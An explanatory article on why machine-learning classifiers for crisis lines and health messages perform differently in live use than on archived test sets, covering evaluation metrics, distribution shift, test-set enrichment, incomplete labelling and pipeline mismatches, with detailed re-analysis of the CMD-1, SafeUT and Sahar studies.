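# Why health text classifiers perform differently on live conversations than on the archives they were trained on

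## Health text classifiers and how they are scored

A health text classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels to text from a health service, such as a crisis-line conversation, a message to a clinic or a doctor's note. Developers build nearly all current classifiers by machine learning. They give a model many stored texts with labels that staff chose, adjust it until its output matches those labels, and then score it on stored texts that they held back. When a service applies the same model to new conversations, its scores often differ from the test scores, usually for the worse but sometimes for the better. Much of the gap comes from differences between the training data and the data in use, which researchers call distribution shift. Chance and the design of the original test explain some of the rest.

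### From text to flag

Most recent classifiers start from a language model already trained on a large general collection of text. The model converts a conversation into a vector of numbers that encodes the words in their context. Developers add a small final layer that converts the vector into a score between 0 and 1 for each label, then train the whole model on the service's own archive. Standard models accept at most 512 words. In *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021) found that 82% of conversations at Shout, a British text line, were longer than that, so they used a model designed for long documents.

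A threshold then converts each score into a decision, producing a flag if the classifier has one label or a set of tags if it has many. *FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for the Canadian youth line Kids Help Phone that scores each conversation on 19 issues and tags it with every issue that scores at least 0.25.

Health services have three main uses for such programs. Triage moves urgent messages up a queue and has to work from very little text. For example, Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a night of record traffic at the American text line in December 2017, when the algorithm flagged a texter whose first message reported an overdose. Tagging happens after a conversation has ended, when the whole exchange is available, and saves the responder from filling in part of a form. Hospitals also search clinical notes for events that nobody entered as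 a code, such as a fall or an episode of self-harm. The same service may therefore need quite different models for the first message and the full transcript.

### Present use by crisis lines

It is uncertain how many crisis lines run classifiers. In *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, their plan for a review of the research, Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026) write that the extent of AI use in the sector is unknown. They were still screening 3,380 records in June 2026 and expect results by winter 2027.

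Individual organisations disclose a little about their use of automation. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (version of 17 April 2026) states that the line "may" use automated processes to order the queue by urgency. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) states more definitely that Crisis Text Line uses AI for triage and for training volunteers, while human counsellors handle every conversation. It also reports that Trans Lifeline rules out any machine learning in its support.

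Most published work on tagging describes research rather than live use. Obadinma and colleagues named live use of their tool as the next step. Two years later, Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, still describe it as routine for Kids Help Phone volunteers to choose labels at the end of each conversation, and their results come from stored data. Looking at new crisis-line methods more generally, Castillo, Dela Cruz and colleagues, in *Innovations in Crisis Line Interventions*, found 42 studies of methods that go beyond usual care, some of them AI support for responders. Only seven of those studies evaluated the method they described.

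### Scores on 1,000 messages

Suppose that 1,000 messages reach a crisis line, that 50 come from people in crisis, and that a classifier flags 135 of the 1,000.

| | True crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The event rate, or prevalence, is the share of messages that belong to the target class, 50/1,000 = 5%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true crises that the model flags, 40/50 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of other messages that the model does not flag, 855/950 = 0.90. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, 40/135 = 0.30. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 + 0.80), or about 0.43. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by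 flagging everything.

Accuracy is misleading when the event is rare. The classifier in the table is right 895 times in 1,000, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 950 times. Tagging has the same problem, because most labels do not apply to most conversations. Badawi and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.96 but a recall of 0.67 for a model that chose among 39 labels, measured against the labels on which all three expert annotators agreed.

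All the figures in the table depend on the threshold. If the service lowers it, the model might catch 46 of the 50 crises instead of 40, but raise 190 false alarms instead of 95. Recall would rise to 0.92, while specificity would fall to 0.80 and precision to 0.19. Whether finding six more people is worth 95 more false alarms depends on how many staff are free to read the flagged messages.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The 50 crises and 950 other messages form 47,500 pairs of one crisis and one other message, and an AUC of 0.92 means that the crisis scores higher in 43,700 of them. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a service cannot use AUC alone to estimate how many false alarms to expect on a shift.

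Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. About 30% of messages scored near 0.30 should turn out to be crises. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score, for example, would leave AUC unchanged, but every probability would be wrong and a threshold of 0.25 would catch fewer people. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues report milder miscalibration in a model tested on chats from the German youth line krisenchat. The model reached an average AUC of 0.89 over three classes (no suicidality, suicidal thoughts, and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers methods, plans and attempts). Its probabilities for the two suicidal classes were too high at the lower end of the scale and too low above 0.5, and the researchers concluded that the model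 needs recalibration before clinical use.

Precision also depends on the event rate, and this dependence alone can produce a large gap between test and live scores. Write π for the event rate:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

A classifier's precision depends on the event rate, even when its recall and specificity stay the same. With recall at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, precision is 0.47 at an event rate of 10% and 0.07 at 1%. Test sets often have an artificial event rate. Thomas and colleagues repeated sessions from the rarer classes until all three classes were equal in size, and measured a precision of 0.69 for advanced engagement. Their published figures are consistent with 140 sessions per class, with about 45 sessions of suicidal thoughts misclassified as advanced engagement. At a service with three sessions of suicidal thoughts for each session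 of advanced engagement, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 0.43.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a text and y for its right label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that text with that label, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is the mix of texts that reach the service, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given a text. P(y) is the share of each class, which is the event rate when there is a single yes-or-no label. P(x | y) describes how people in each class write. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between the training data and use. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

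In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Obadinma and colleagues note that Kids Help Phone's conversations from 2023 brought in topics of that year, including natural disasters and political crises. A message about a wildfire should get the same tags however common such messages are, but the model may tag it poorly if the archive held few examples to learn from.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, the share of texters in crisis might double from 5% to 10% for a week after a widely reported suicide, while people in crisis and people not in crisis go on writing as they did before. AUC would stay the same, as would recall and specificity at a fixed threshold. Precision at that threshold would rise, which is one way a live score can be higher than the test score.

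Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which means the correct label for the same text changes because words have changed meaning or the service has changed its labelling rules. Badawi and colleagues, working with responders, expanded Kids Help Phone's 19 labels to 39, adding a separate label for racism. A model trained on the old labels would tag a conversation about racist insults as something else, such as bullying. That was once the best label available, but under the new list it misses the main point. Training on more archived data labelled under the old rules would not correct this error.

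Label shift and concept shift partly overlap, because a change in the event rate also changes P(y | x) for ambiguous texts. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of a crisis given the text equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old prior odds. If a message has a well-calibrated score of 0.30 at an event rate of 5%, the right probability for the same message is about 0.48 at 10% and about 0.08 at 1%, even though the language has not changed. A developer who knows both event rates can correct the scores with this formula, but after a change of meaning or of rules, somebody has to label new texts.

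In real services, several kinds of change usually happen together. A campaign in schools may bring younger texters, a higher share of bullying cases and slang that isn't in the archive, all in the same month.

### Four kinds of evidence

Developers usually begin with a random split, in which they shuffle the archive and hold back part of it as the test set. Thomas and colleagues did this with krisenchat sessions from November 2021 to April 2022. This tests whether the model has learned something that carries over to texts it has not seen. But shuffling gives the training and test sets nearly the same P(x, y), so the test can reveal almost nothing about shift. Shuffling may also put texts by the same person in both sets. Kids Help Phone's archive of 703,975 conversations came from 340,512 people, an average of about two each, and the data do not link conversations by the same person.

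A temporal split tests the model only on cases from after the training period. With the krisenchat data, it would have meant training on the winter months and testing on April. The test then includes changes that come with time, such as new topics, a different mix of classes and perhaps a revised label list. However, the test texts are still complete, archived texts that the service has cleaned. The developers can also change the model after seeing the result and test again on the same months, so after a few rounds the later period is no longer new to them.

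In a silent test, developers fix the model, then run it on new cases in its intended setting without showing staff the output. Nobody can have tuned the model to these cases, because they did not exist when it was finished. The test also uses the live feed, where text may arrive in pieces or in a different format from the stored version. Because staff do not see the output, it cannot influence the labels they choose.

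A service can learn whether a classifier gets people help sooner only in live deployment, when staff see its flags and act on them or ignore them. For example, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports a cut in waiting times from 10 hours to under 10 minutes for the telehealth crisis detector CMD-1. But accuracy becomes harder to measure, because responders may simply accept the tags the model suggests, and the model then appears to be right partly because it made the suggestion.

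Comparing scores across these tests can help locate a problem. Suppose recall is 0.80 on a random split, 0.76 on a temporal split and 0.68 in a silent test. The first drop, of 4 points, suggests change over time. The further drop of 8 points could come from the live feed, but the silent test also uses later data, so time may account for part of it. But if each test contained only 50 true crises, chance could explain both drops, because the 95% confidence interval around a recall of 0.80 would run from about 0.67 to 0.89.

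## How the archive is sampled and labelled

A classifier's test score depends partly on which archived messages the developer chooses to label, even before messages change over time or come from a new population. Crisis messages are rare, so a random sample small enough to label by hand would contain very few of them. Developers therefore search the archive for likely crises and label those. This test set has enough crises to measure recall, but its non-crisis messages may be harder or easier to classify than the ones a service receives on an ordinary day.

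CMD-1, the telehealth crisis detector with the reported cut in waiting times, is an early case published in enough detail to follow from start to finish. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe building it from stored chat messages and then running it live for a month. Its AUC and specificity were much higher in live use than in the archive test, and the published explanation accounts for only part of the rise.

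### Building the CMD-1 archive

Cerebral, an American telehealth company, lets patients message their care team about anything from appointments to medication. Its chat system carried about ten million messages between April 2021 and April 2022. The developers drew 200,000 at random and removed those sent by staff, leaving 54,263 from patients. They then discarded every message that contained none of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible". This keyword filter removed 50,213 messages, or 93%. Removing duplicates left 3,969.

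Nobody labelled the messages that the filter removed, so the archive cannot show how many crises the filter misses. Archive scores apply only to messages that contain a listed phrase.

The developers first labelled a random 596 of the remaining messages. A message counted as a crisis if it suggested suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury, and ambiguous messages such as "I need help" counted too. Even after filtering, only 17 of the 596 (2.8%) were crisis messages. At that rate, even labelling the whole pool would not have yielded a few hundred.

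They instead used a tracker in which Cerebral's crisis team recorded every patient crisis that reached the team. For each entry, they labelled the messages the patient had sent in the preceding seven days. This added 606 messages, of which 365 (60%) were crises. Adding likely cases in this way is called enrichment. The combined set had 1,202 messages and 382 crises, an event rate of 32%.

A random 60:40 split gave 721 messages for training and 481 for testing. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weights for words and phrases of up to five words and converts the sum into a probability. To choose a threshold, the developers asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one crisis. The group settled on 20. With each missed crisis counted as 20 false alarms, the error total was lowest at a threshold of 0.01.

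Before deployment, the developers retrained the model on all 1,202 labelled messages, including the 481 that had served as the test set. This is a sensible use of scarce labels, but the archive score comes from the earlier model and the live score from the retrained one. The retrained model had two thirds more training messages.

### Scores in the archive and in live use

CMD-1 went live in October 2022. Every ten minutes, a program ran the filter and the model on new messages and posted the flagged ones to a Slack channel. Crisis specialists read them there and marked each flag as appropriate or inappropriate.

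The table combines the published figures with counts calculated from them. The last column gives ranges because there are two conflicting counts of the crises the filter missed.

| | Archive test | Live, passed the filter | Live, all patient messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 9,795 | 102,471 |
| Crises | 158 | 529 | 533 or 557 |
| Flagged | 441 | about 782 | about 782 |
| Crises flagged | 156 | 516 | 516 |
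| Recall | 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.97 or 0.93 |
| Specificity | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In the archive test, CMD-1 flagged 441 of 481 messages with a precision of 0.35, barely above the 0.33 it would have achieved by flagging all of them. On this evidence alone, a service might reasonably have rejected it. In live use, however, it raised about 25 alerts a day from some 3,300 patient messages, and about two thirds of the alerts were correct.

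AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.975. Swaminathan and colleagues also report a live AUC of 0.99, which they attribute to the regression model without the filter. The archive contained only messages that had passed the filter, so a fair comparison would use only October messages that had also passed it. The rise is large whichever of the two figures describes those messages.

### Precision and the event rate

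Of the live columns, the middle one matches the archive. The published results give its specificity of 0.97 as the figure for all 102,471 messages, but this cannot be right given the relation between precision and event rate.

Take N messages with an event rate of π. The model flags recall × πN of the crises and (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)N of the other messages. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones cancels N and turns the earlier formula for precision into odds, which are easier to work with:

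true alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × recall / (1 − specificity)

With a recall of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.97, the second factor (recall divided by the false positive rate) is 32.5. Among the messages that passed the filter, the event rate was 5.4%, so the odds of a crisis were 0.057. Multiplying the two gives about 1.9 true alarms for each false one, or a precision of 0.65, which matches the published 0.66 to within rounding. Over all patient messages, the published event rate was 0.55%, so the same recall and specificity would give 0.18 true alarms for each false one, or a precision of 0.15.

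Two other published details support the same conclusion. The confidence interval for the specificity, 0.966 to 0.973, has the width expected from about 9,300 negatives; with 100,000 negatives it would be less than a third as wide. The developers also report daily specificity, which ranged from 0.994 to 0.999. The monthly figure of 0.970 is lower than every daily figure, which is possible only if the monthly and daily figures cover different messages.

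The difference matters for staffing. A manager who applied a specificity of 0.97 to all patient messages would expect about 3,060 false alarms a month, or nearly 100 a day. The actual number was about 266, fewer than nine a day, because the filter had already removed 90% of messages.

More often, a test set contains too many crises and makes precision look too high, as with the krisenchat model. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a precision of 0.875, a recall of 0.967 and a specificity of 0.978 for suicide risk. At CMD-1's event rate of 0.55%, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 0.20.

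### Why the live scores were higher

A change in event rate alone cannot explain the rise in AUC or specificity, because neither measure depends on event rate. The kind of negative messages in each sample can affect both measures a great deal, and Swaminathan and colleagues base their explanation on this. Messages from the week before a crisis are often bleak even when they do not report one; one patient in the archive wrote of no longer wanting anything. The live feed included messages of thanks for help in arranging an appointment, which any usable model would classify as negative.

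The developers' counts limit how much this can explain. The tracker supplied 241 of the archive's 820 negatives, or 29%. The other 579 came from the random sample of messages that had passed the filter, so they should resemble the live negatives that passed it. If they did, about 228 of the 323 negatives in the archive test were similar to live ones. At the live specificity of 0.97, the model would have left about 221 of those unflagged, even if it had flagged every message from the tracker, but it left only 38 of the 323 unflagged.

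Much of the rise in specificity probably came from a different threshold. The median score of negatives was 0.079 in the archive and 0.019 in live use, both above the stated threshold of 0.01. That threshold would therefore have flagged more than half of the live negatives that reached the model, producing at least 4,600 false alarms instead of 266. A quarter of the live negatives scored above 0.069, so a specificity of 0.97 would need a threshold higher than that. Either CMD-1 ran with a higher threshold than the published one, or the published scores come from a different version of the model, perhaps the one before retraining. The archive figures fit a threshold of 0.01, but a threshold of 0.17 on the same messages would have raised specificity from 0.12 to 0.75, with an unknown loss of recall.

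AUC does not depend on the threshold, so hard negatives may explain more of its rise. The AUC of a mixed sample is the average of the AUCs for each kind of negative, weighted by their shares. Suppose that the model separated crises from ordinary negatives as well in the archive as it did in October, with an AUC of 0.975. For the total to come out at 0.82, its AUC against the tracker negatives would have to be:

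(0.82 − 0.71 × 0.975) / 0.29 ≈ 0.45

This is slightly worse than guessing. Using the upper end of the confidence interval for the archive AUC gives 0.59, still close to chance. Such a result is possible for messages that distressed patients wrote within days of a crisis, but it is an extreme result to assume. More likely, hard negatives explain part of the rise, and retraining and the live labels explain some of the rest. The patients had also changed. For example, 29% of those in the archive test had been in treatment for two to four weeks, compared with 51% of those whose live messages passed the filter.

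The developers could easily have tested this explanation directly by reporting the archive AUC separately for the 579 ordinary negatives and the 241 from the tracker. If the AUC for the ordinary negatives had been near 0.975, the explanation would have held.

### Thinning the negatives

Swaminathan and colleagues randomly removed negatives from the October data until the event rate matched the archive's, and repeated this 100 times. The median AUC was 0.82, the same as in the archive. They concluded that CMD-1 had performed comparably in both settings, and that the proportion and type of non-crisis messages largely explained the difference in AUC.

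Random removal should not have this effect. For each negative message j, let a(j) be the share of crises that score higher than it. With n negatives, AUC is the average of these shares:

AUC = [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(n)] / n

A random subset of the negatives has the same expected average as the full set, so thinning makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The noise is also too small to explain the result. The developers would have kept about 1,080 negatives to match the archive's event rate with 529 crises. Since every a(j) lies between 0 and 1 and their mean is 0.975, the standard deviation of the thinned AUC cannot exceed 0.005, and nearly all of the 100 repetitions should have landed between 0.96 and 0.99.

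The article describes the modified set as having "down-sampled true negatives", which suggests another possibility. In statistics, a true negative usually means a message that the model correctly left unflagged. If the procedure removed only those, all 266 false alarms stayed in the sample and made up a quarter of the remaining negatives, instead of 3%. False alarms are by definition the negatives with the highest scores, so AUC would fall.

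Even so, AUC would probably not fall to 0.82. If crises and false alarms were in random order among the flagged messages, it would drop from 0.975 to about 0.87. To reach 0.82, false alarms would have to outscore real crises in most pairs. That fits poorly with the developers' finding that predicted probabilities above 0.5 were reasonably close to observed frequencies, which implies that higher scores went with more crises. The article does not specify which messages the procedure removed, so the source of the match is unclear. Until someone explains it, the check does not support the claim that CMD-1 performed equally well in both settings.

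### Labels for messages that nobody reviewed

The archive and the live test also differed in who decided which messages were crises. For the archive, three trained labellers worked from a written definition and passed doubtful cases to crisis specialists. On a sample of 300 messages, the labellers agreed perfectly on 92.8%. In the October live test, specialists labelled only the messages the model had flagged. An unflagged message counted as a crisis only if other staff noticed it and passed it on, and a specialist entered it in a spreadsheet. All other unflagged messages, about 101,700, went into the results as correct rejections.

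Swaminathan and colleagues expected this method to miss very few crisis messages, because Cerebral's policy requires staff to send every one to the specialists. Under that policy, staff probably passed on the blatant cases. But a busy support worker might have answered a vague message such as "I'm so depressed" without passing it on, even though the archive labellers would have counted it as a crisis.

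Recall is very sensitive to unrecorded crises because there are so many unflagged messages. If 40 of the unflagged messages were unrecorded crises, or about one in 2,500, recall over all messages would fall from 0.97 to 0.90. If 112 were, or about one in 900, it would fall to 0.80. Unrecorded crises also inflate AUC because they are counted as negatives with low scores.

The number of crises that the filter missed is also uncertain. The description of the data lists 28 among the 92,676 messages that the filter stopped, but the error analysis lists only 4, with phrases such as "tired of being alive" that were not on the keyword list. The filter's published recall of 0.993 fits a count of 4 (529/533 = 0.992), while the published event rate of 0.55% fits 28 better. CMD-1 flagged 516 of the 529 crises that passed the filter, which gives the headline recall of 0.975. That figure excludes the crises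 that the filter missed. Including them lowers recall to 0.97 (516/533) if the filter missed 4, or 0.93 (516/557) if it missed 28.

The standard for a crisis may also have shifted between the two periods. In a random sample of archive messages that passed the filter, 2.8% were crises (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7% to 4.5%), compared with 5.4% in October. The increase may have other causes, since the developers had extended the keyword list and stopped removing duplicates, and patients may have reported more crises. But a specialist deciding whether a message was "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged" is also answering a slightly different question from a labeller with a blank form.

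### Later evaluations

Basu, Patel and colleagues have since tested classifiers on real patient messages with more complete labels (*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, 2026). They used 2,000 stored text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled every message without seeing any model output, and found hazards, including medical emergencies as well as mental health crises, in 8.2% of the messages.

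One of the models tested was a logistic regression on word and phrase weights, much like CMD-1. It had a recall of 0.97, a specificity of 0.09 and a precision of 0.09, so it found 160 of 165 hazards but raised 1,665 false alarms. The recall and specificity are close to CMD-1's archive results. Its AUC was 0.59, so no threshold would have made it a good classifier.

The choice of negatives may again explain part of the difference from CMD-1's live results. Basu and colleagues excluded purely administrative messages, such as billing or appointment queries, which are the easiest to reject. Their hazards were also more varied, and they trained on only 570 messages. Still, their physicians read all 2,000 test messages, so a missed hazard could not be counted as a correct rejection just because nobody had read the message.

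The study also used a comparison set of 41 scenarios written by physicians, 27 of which (66%) were hazards. If hazards were that common in real messages, the logistic regression's precision would be about 0.67 instead of 0.09, assuming its recall and specificity stayed the same.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of live conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A separate classifier monitors what users write to Ash for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. To look for cases it had missed, the researchers had a language model judge 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, four times each. Clinicians then reviewed conversations that the model had flagged and the classifier had not.

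A review confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 conversations about suicide or self-injury. In 77 of these, the chatbot had given the user crisis resources. Under CMD-1's labelling rule, all 80 would have counted as correct rejections unless staff had reported them. The count also depends on how the researchers selected conversations for review. In September, they selected any conversation that the judge flagged in at least one of its four readings. In December, they required three flags, because the September rule had produced more false alarms than clinicians could review.

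The clinicians did not check the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged, so the classifier's recall is unknown. If all 456 were genuine, recall would be 456/536, or 0.85, among the conversations that clinicians reviewed or both systems flagged. Any false alarms among the 456 would lower it.

Stamatis and colleagues also gave clinicians a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations, without showing them the judge's or the classifier's results. Six (1.0%) concerned suicide or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, along with 5 of the other 594, for a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 6/11, or 0.55. The precision formula gives the same value at this event rate. This sample avoids both enrichment and presumed negatives, but with only six positive cases, the confidence interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%. At an event rate of 1%, clinicians would have to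 read about 5,000 conversations to find 50 cases.

A prospective study of another chatbot, Sona, used a test set with unusually easy negatives. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) used a large language model to read each conversation after it ended and alert clinicians to signs of suicidal thoughts. It raised 50 alerts among 650 participants recruited in July 2026. The researchers measured the same classifier's accuracy on a public benchmark of dialogues that four clinical experts had labelled. The classifier flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and 2 of the 309 negatives, a specificity of 99.4%.

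The 309 dialogues were "strict" negatives, meaning that none contained even a weaker warning sign. CMD-1's archive had an excess of borderline messages, but this benchmark had none, so the specificity measured on it is probably higher than it would be in a service where many users are distressed but not suicidal.

Glasner and colleagues looked for missed cases in the live data only among participants who had triggered a conversational alert or reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, and they found none. The questionnaire was a check that did not depend on the classifier, and CMD-1 had no such check. But 478 of the 650 participants had triggered neither kind of alert. If any of them mentioned suicide only in conversation and the classifier missed it, this review would not have found the case.

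## Differences between archived text and live text

Even a fairly sampled and well-labelled archive can give a misleading score if the live system sends the model different text. A data pipeline is the series of steps that extracts, cleans and delivers text to a model or an archive. Many services have two, one that fills the archive after conversations end and one that feeds the live model. A difference between them can lower accuracy even when the same people write in the same way about the same problems. The service can often fix this difference because its own systems create it.

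### Cleaning and record-keeping

Researchers usually receive crisis conversations with the names removed. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. The helpline transcribed the recordings on site and ran a program that removed the names of people, places and organisations before it shared the text. Transcripts like these give a model almost no names to train on, but names are common in live text. Some of the missing details also bear on risk. For example, the name of a bridge may be the only sign that a caller is standing on one. The study did not compare scrubbed and unscrubbed versions of the same calls, so the size of the effect is unknown. A helpline that runs the scrubbing program itself could also run it on live text, which would remove most of the difference but add some delay.

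Staff fill in other parts of a record only after a conversation ends. At Sahar, an Israeli crisis chat line, counsellors write a summary of each conversation and record whether it showed suicide risk, according to *Combining Psychological Theory with Language Models for Suicide Risk Detection* (Izmaylov, Bialer and colleagues, 2023). A model given those summaries would score very well in testing but be useless for triage, because nobody has written the summary while the person is still waiting. The same problem could arise with the priority level that the Canadian tool FAIIR takes as input before the scrubbed conversation, if staff can change that level later.

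Duplicate messages were removed from CMD-1's archive but not from its live feed, which affects how errors are counted. If someone sends a crisis message three times and the model misses it each time, that counts as one miss in the archive test and three in the live test. This probably made little difference for CMD-1, because its archive contained only 81 duplicates, but it could matter more at a service where distressed people often resend unanswered messages.

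Archives also leave out cases that a live system has to handle. Ma and colleagues started with 987 transcripts of calls lasting five to ten minutes, but only 545 matched a service record. They then dropped calls with conflicting duplicate records, too few recorded answers about suicidal thoughts, or a faulty English translation, which left 383 calls (39%). Their best model, which read the translations, found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in its test set. But 29 of the 438 transcripts checked for translation quality had failed, and a live system would have no usable text for such calls. The researchers recommend testing on consecutive incoming calls before any use in practice.

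Length limits can also differ. *Detecting Suicide Risk in Online Counseling Services* (Bialer, 2022) reported an AUC of 0.91 for an early model on Sahar's chats. According to Izmaylov and colleagues, that model used only the help-seeker's messages and cut them off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while whole chats average 617. Their model encodes each message separately, so it needs no cut-off. Before they added any psychological knowledge, this model raised recall from 0.60 to 0.73, with a small loss of precision. It also used the counsellor's messages, so the longer text may not explain the whole gain.

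Archived and live text can differ when the two systems apply a length limit differently. For example, a model may have learned from the first 512 tokens of each chat, while the live system sends it the latest 512. Translation can also change how much text is cut. The English versions of the Lebanese calls were about 28% longer than the Arabic ones, so a 1,000-word limit would shorten fewer than a quarter of the Arabic transcripts but more than a quarter of the translations.

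### Finished conversations and opening turns

The largest difference is usually that archived conversations are finished, while a triage classifier has only the first few messages. Many services answer people in order of arrival, and Swaminathan and colleagues note that in 2020 the American national lifeline could respond to only about 30% of its chats and 56% of its texts. A triage score is useful only while the person is still in the queue, before a counsellor has asked anything.

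Much of the evidence in a finished transcript comes from answers to the counsellor's questions. *Text Psychometrics*, a study of Crisis Text Line conversations, describes counsellors asking about suicidal thoughts, plans, access to means and a 48-hour timeframe, in that order. The answer that identifies the most urgent cases therefore comes last. The counsellor's own messages also contain clues, because counsellors are trained to begin a risk assessment immediately when a texter may be suicidal. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) found a measurable difference in counsellors' messages in the first fifth of such conversations. A model that reads both sides can score well partly by detecting that a counsellor has already noticed the risk.

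Let m₁, m₂, …, m_T be the messages of a conversation, y the label for the whole of it, and f the model. The archive test compares f(m₁, …, m_T) with y. Live triage has to predict the same y from f(m₁, …, m_k), where k may be only 1 or 2. This can lower accuracy for two separate reasons:

- The opening may not contain the evidence. If a texter writes only "hi, can I talk to someone", no model can know whether a plan will come up 20 minutes later.
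- The model may handle short texts badly because it learned from long ones. In an archive, a transcript with one message usually comes from somebody who left at once, and a counsellor who learned nothing about them may have recorded low risk. A model can learn from this that short conversations are safe. In live use, every conversation is short at first.

Training on openings can reduce the second loss, which comes from the mismatch between finished conversations and openings, but not the first. A developer can separate the two losses by training one model on finished conversations and another on openings, then testing both on openings. The difference in accuracy shows how much of the loss came from the mismatch. Izmaylov and colleagues included openings of increasing length in one stage of their training.

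### The SafeUT study

*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 encounters from SafeUT, a crisis chat app serving Utah and parts of neighbouring states. The encounters took place between June 2020 and April 2021 and contained 273,804 messages, or about 46 each. The counsellors, all clinical social workers, had rated the suicide risk of each encounter as a whole. The researchers combined moderate risk, high risk and emergency referral into one "higher risk" class, which made up 14.7% of encounters.

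One classifier was a general language model that was first adapted to crisis counselling with 120,000 SafeUT encounters, then trained on 80% of the labelled ones. On the 10% held back for testing, it had an average AUC of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93, but it missed 38% of the higher-risk encounters. The test set had only about 88 of these, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 28% to 48%. A simpler model based on word frequencies had almost the same AUC, 0.88, but missed 60%.

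These figures describe finished encounters, so they do not show how many people the model would identify while those people were still waiting. Broadbent and colleagues traced predicted risk message by message in three encounters: one correct alarm, one false alarm and one miss. In the first, the risk jumped when the client wrote of wanting to kill themselves. It also rose when a distressed client stopped replying. In the missed case, it was higher while the client was in active distress, then fell as the distress eased and the conversation turned casual.

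The last pattern may explain some of the misses. Four reviewers reread all 32 higher-risk encounters that the best version of the model had missed, and found that 20 ended with the client's problem resolved. The counsellors had been told to rate the whole encounter, but the model's final score may have reflected mainly how the encounter ended. The reviewers judged 15 of the 32 to be lower risk. However, they reread only cases where the model and counsellor disagreed, so correcting those labels could only improve the model's measured performance.

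A live system could instead rescore the conversation after every message and raise an alert as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Recall and false alarms could then only increase, because this rule flags every conversation that ends above the threshold, along with those that crossed it earlier but ended below it. SafeUT's false-positive rate of 7% is therefore a minimum for such a system at the same threshold, and the service would need to choose a new threshold.

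Broadbent and colleagues suggest that labels for whole encounters may be enough to train a model to recognise risk in individual messages, but three encounters are too few to establish this. A fuller test would measure recall and false alarms after the client's first, third and tenth messages across the whole test set.

### Tests on partial conversations

Researchers have analyzed partial chats from Sahar. Izmaylov and colleagues gave their model increasing shares of each chat, and it outperformed Bialer's model at every share. In *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) examined which kinds of language were associated with risk at each stage. Language expressing hopelessness was associated with 2.73 times the odds of suicide risk in the first 20% of a chat, and 2.08 times over the whole chat. Mentions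 of bullying became associated with lower risk only once 80% of the chat was available.

Some useful evidence therefore appears early, but an odds ratio does not measure how many cases a model would catch. Hopelessness could be a strong sign when someone expresses it and still be absent from most openings. The first fifth of an average Sahar chat is also about 11 messages, some of them from the counsellor, which is much more than a queue usually provides. A live system cannot score "the first 20%" because the chat's final length is not yet known, so a test after a fixed number of messages is closer to real use.

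More recent turn-by-turn work comes mostly from other settings. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on segments of Chinese group chats from Telegram, showing them the first 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or all of each segment. The models recognised segments without risk even at 30%, but they recognised few suicide attempts early on and improved substantially only when they could see most of a segment.

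This result probably exaggerates how late the evidence would appear on a crisis line. The researchers built each segment by finding a message with a suicide-related word or phrase and adding messages from before and after it, so that message will often come after the first 30% of the segment. People who contact a crisis line also open the conversation to ask for help, unlike members of a group chat. The early success on segments without risk is weak evidence too, since a model that answered "no risk" whenever it lacked information would get all of them right.

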